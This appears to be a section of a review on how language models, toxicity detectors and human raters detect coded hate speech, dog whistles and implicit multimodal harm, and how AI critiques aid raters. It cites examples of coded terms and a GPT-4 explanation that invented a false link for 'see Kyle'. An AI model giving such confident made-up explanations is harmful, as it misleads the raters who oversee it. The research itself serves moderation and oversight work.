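GPT-4 was much better than the workers at telling the coded sentences from the harmless ones, with a d′ of about 2.1 compared with their 0.9. But without examples, it could define the code in only about a quarter of the coded sentences. Models sometimes reacted to a provocative word that wasn't the code. Mixtral, also without examples, had a slightly lower F1 than the workers on the yes-or-no question (61.9 against 64.8).

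Those models date from 2023. Newer tests use different material, so they don't directly show how much models have improved, but they show that current models still miss a lot.

Firoozfar and colleagues used 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a post contained a coded expression 79% of the time, DeepSeek V4 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82%. Always answering "no" would have scored 55%. The codes were mostly ways to avoid moderation, such as a string of emojis for "porn star", so the test is only loosely related to hidden hostility.

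Accuracy rose to 83 or 84% when the instructions described eleven ways in which people disguise meaning, such as respelling a word, giving an existing word a new meaning, or naming a person by a nickname. This approach might stay useful longer than a list of terms. GPT-5.4 found 62% of coded expressions, up from 48%, but 71% of what it flagged was correct, down from 79%. An older scheme, built around disguised names in Chinese, made all three models less accurate than having no scheme. Developers should probably worry about the same problem when writing guidelines for people, because raters who get a short list of things to look for may stop looking for anything else.

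Implied hostility is even harder to detect. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), ordinary ways of prompting a model caught between 42% and 59% of the hateful texts, while a system of several AI agents caught 75% and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the non-hateful texts. The agents still misjudged some implied stereotypes that a reader can interpret only with wider social and political knowledge.

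Tests with images give similar results. *AnimalFarm* (2026) used hateful images with animals and other non-human characters. GPT-5.5 detected 74% of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash 68% and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines pictures and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. In one example, a picture of banknotes coming out of a small machine and the caption "look like a million bucks" together suggest counterfeiting. A model described both parts correctly but labelled the combination harmless. GPT-5.5 scored 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives harmful and harmless items equal weight, while six open models scored between 46 and 67.

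Most of the open models improved a lot when the prompt asked them to describe the picture and the text separately and then consider what they meant together. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with that prompt, perhaps because it already did this well. A rating form could ask people to do something similar, such as saying what an answer recommends and then what would happen to a person who followed it. That might help raters catch the advice about skipping tablets, though Saha and colleagues tested only models.

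### What became of the toxicity detectors?

Many developers and researchers use automatic detectors to decide which texts a person should see, so raters may never see the harmful texts that a detector misses. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective API with 7,665 sentences, which they made from 237 hateful templates by filling in a group's ordinary name such as "Jewish", a slur, or a dog whistle such as "cosmopolitan". On average, the detector rated the sentences with dog whistles as the least toxic, whether the dog whistles were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

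Slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also scored lower on average than ordinary group names. The researchers suggest that the detector didn't recognise some of them as referring to people. Its scores are also meant to estimate how a reader would perceive a text, and most readers would find an attack on cosmopolitans milder than an attack on Jews. The detector may have predicted readers' perceptions fairly well, but that doesn't help anyone find what those readers miss.

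More recent results suggest that detectors still depend heavily on individual words. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested several detectors on text written by language models. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective API correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508, so only about 15% of its flags were right. Detectors wrongly flagged one text that began "Gay people are awesome". The study found that the best detectors still performed well overall. Its figures don't cover dog whistles, so they can't show whether Perspective API has come to recognize any since 2023. But a developer who sent raters only the text that such a detector flagged could waste much of the raters' time on harmless text.

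### When the rater and the model have the same blind spot

An AI assistant helps most with harm that the rater would have missed. Suppose a model recognises 70% of the codes in a set of answers and a rater recognises 20%. If what they know is unrelated, together they will recognise 76%. If the rater knows only famous codes that the model also knows, the total stays at 70%, though the rater may still catch the model's false alarms.

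People and models probably know some of the same codes, because both learn them from public text. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles, its answers included 69% of the glossary's formal political terms but only 13% of its informal internet terms. GPT-3 was also worse at explaining transphobic codes than racist ones, possibly because many transphobic codes are recent. A rater who follows the news but spends little time on fringe forums might have similar gaps.

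*ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that some French social media users write "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini explained the phrase "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes" in one post as a price comparison. The paper notes that a human annotator who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake. Reading the model's confident explanation might also keep that annotator from questioning why the post mentioned Swedes.

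A model's explanation can mislead people even when its verdict is right. Mendelsohn and colleagues gave GPT-4 a message containing "did you see Kyle?", which white supremacists use because "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". The model correctly detected white supremacy, but its explanation missed the phrase and gave a made-up connection instead. A rater who trusted that explanation would mark the message correctly but apply a false rule to the next one.

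In Huang, Kwak and An's experiment, crowdworkers seem to have followed whichever explanation of a tweet they read, whether ChatGPT or a human annotator wrote it. An assistant's effect on raters therefore depends on how often the assistant is right about the items they find difficult.

A developer can reduce this risk by recording the rater's own judgement before showing the model's, as *SAFE-Teen* did with its clinicians. Raters can still change their judgement, but on items with known answers the developer can see how often they gave up a correct one because the model disagreed.

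Models can also check labels after people have given them. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a text and its human label into a model's prompt as an example, then asked the model to label the same text. Copying the label is the easiest response, so if the model gives a different one, the original may be unreasonable and worth reviewing. The larger models copied most of the human labels and rejected many random ones, while smaller models tended to copy any label they were given.

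The study mostly concerned emotions and moral values, where several answers can be reasonable. For covert harm, the method would work better on careless errors than on errors caused by ignorance. If a model hasn't learned that "Suédois" is a code, it will accept the label "harmless". It might even reject the label of the one rater who recognised the code, so a developer would be unwise to let it replace labels without human review.

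### AI critiques and working raters

A critique gives the rater more information than a flag by explaining what may be wrong with an answer and why. In 2024, OpenAI tested critiques from CriticGPT, a model it had trained to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors using CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

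This is the closest any of these methods has come to being tested on working preference raters, since the participants were contractors reviewing a chatbot's output for its developer. Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers judged tweets, Chehbouni and colleagues labelled their own data, and the people trained in the research on appraisal and inoculation were managers, students and members of the public. Most of the tests of AI detection used no human raters.

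The CriticGPT result should carry over best to misleading advice. A critique such as "blood pressure tablets work only if he takes them every day" gives the rater a claim to look up, much as a programmer can run the code to check a reported bug. Coded hostility is harder to check. Given a critique that "cosmopolitan" means Jews in a speech about a factory, a rater can confirm that some people use the word that way, but still has to decide whether this sentence does. A rater who doesn't know the coded meaning may accept either this critique or the opposite one because it sounds informed.
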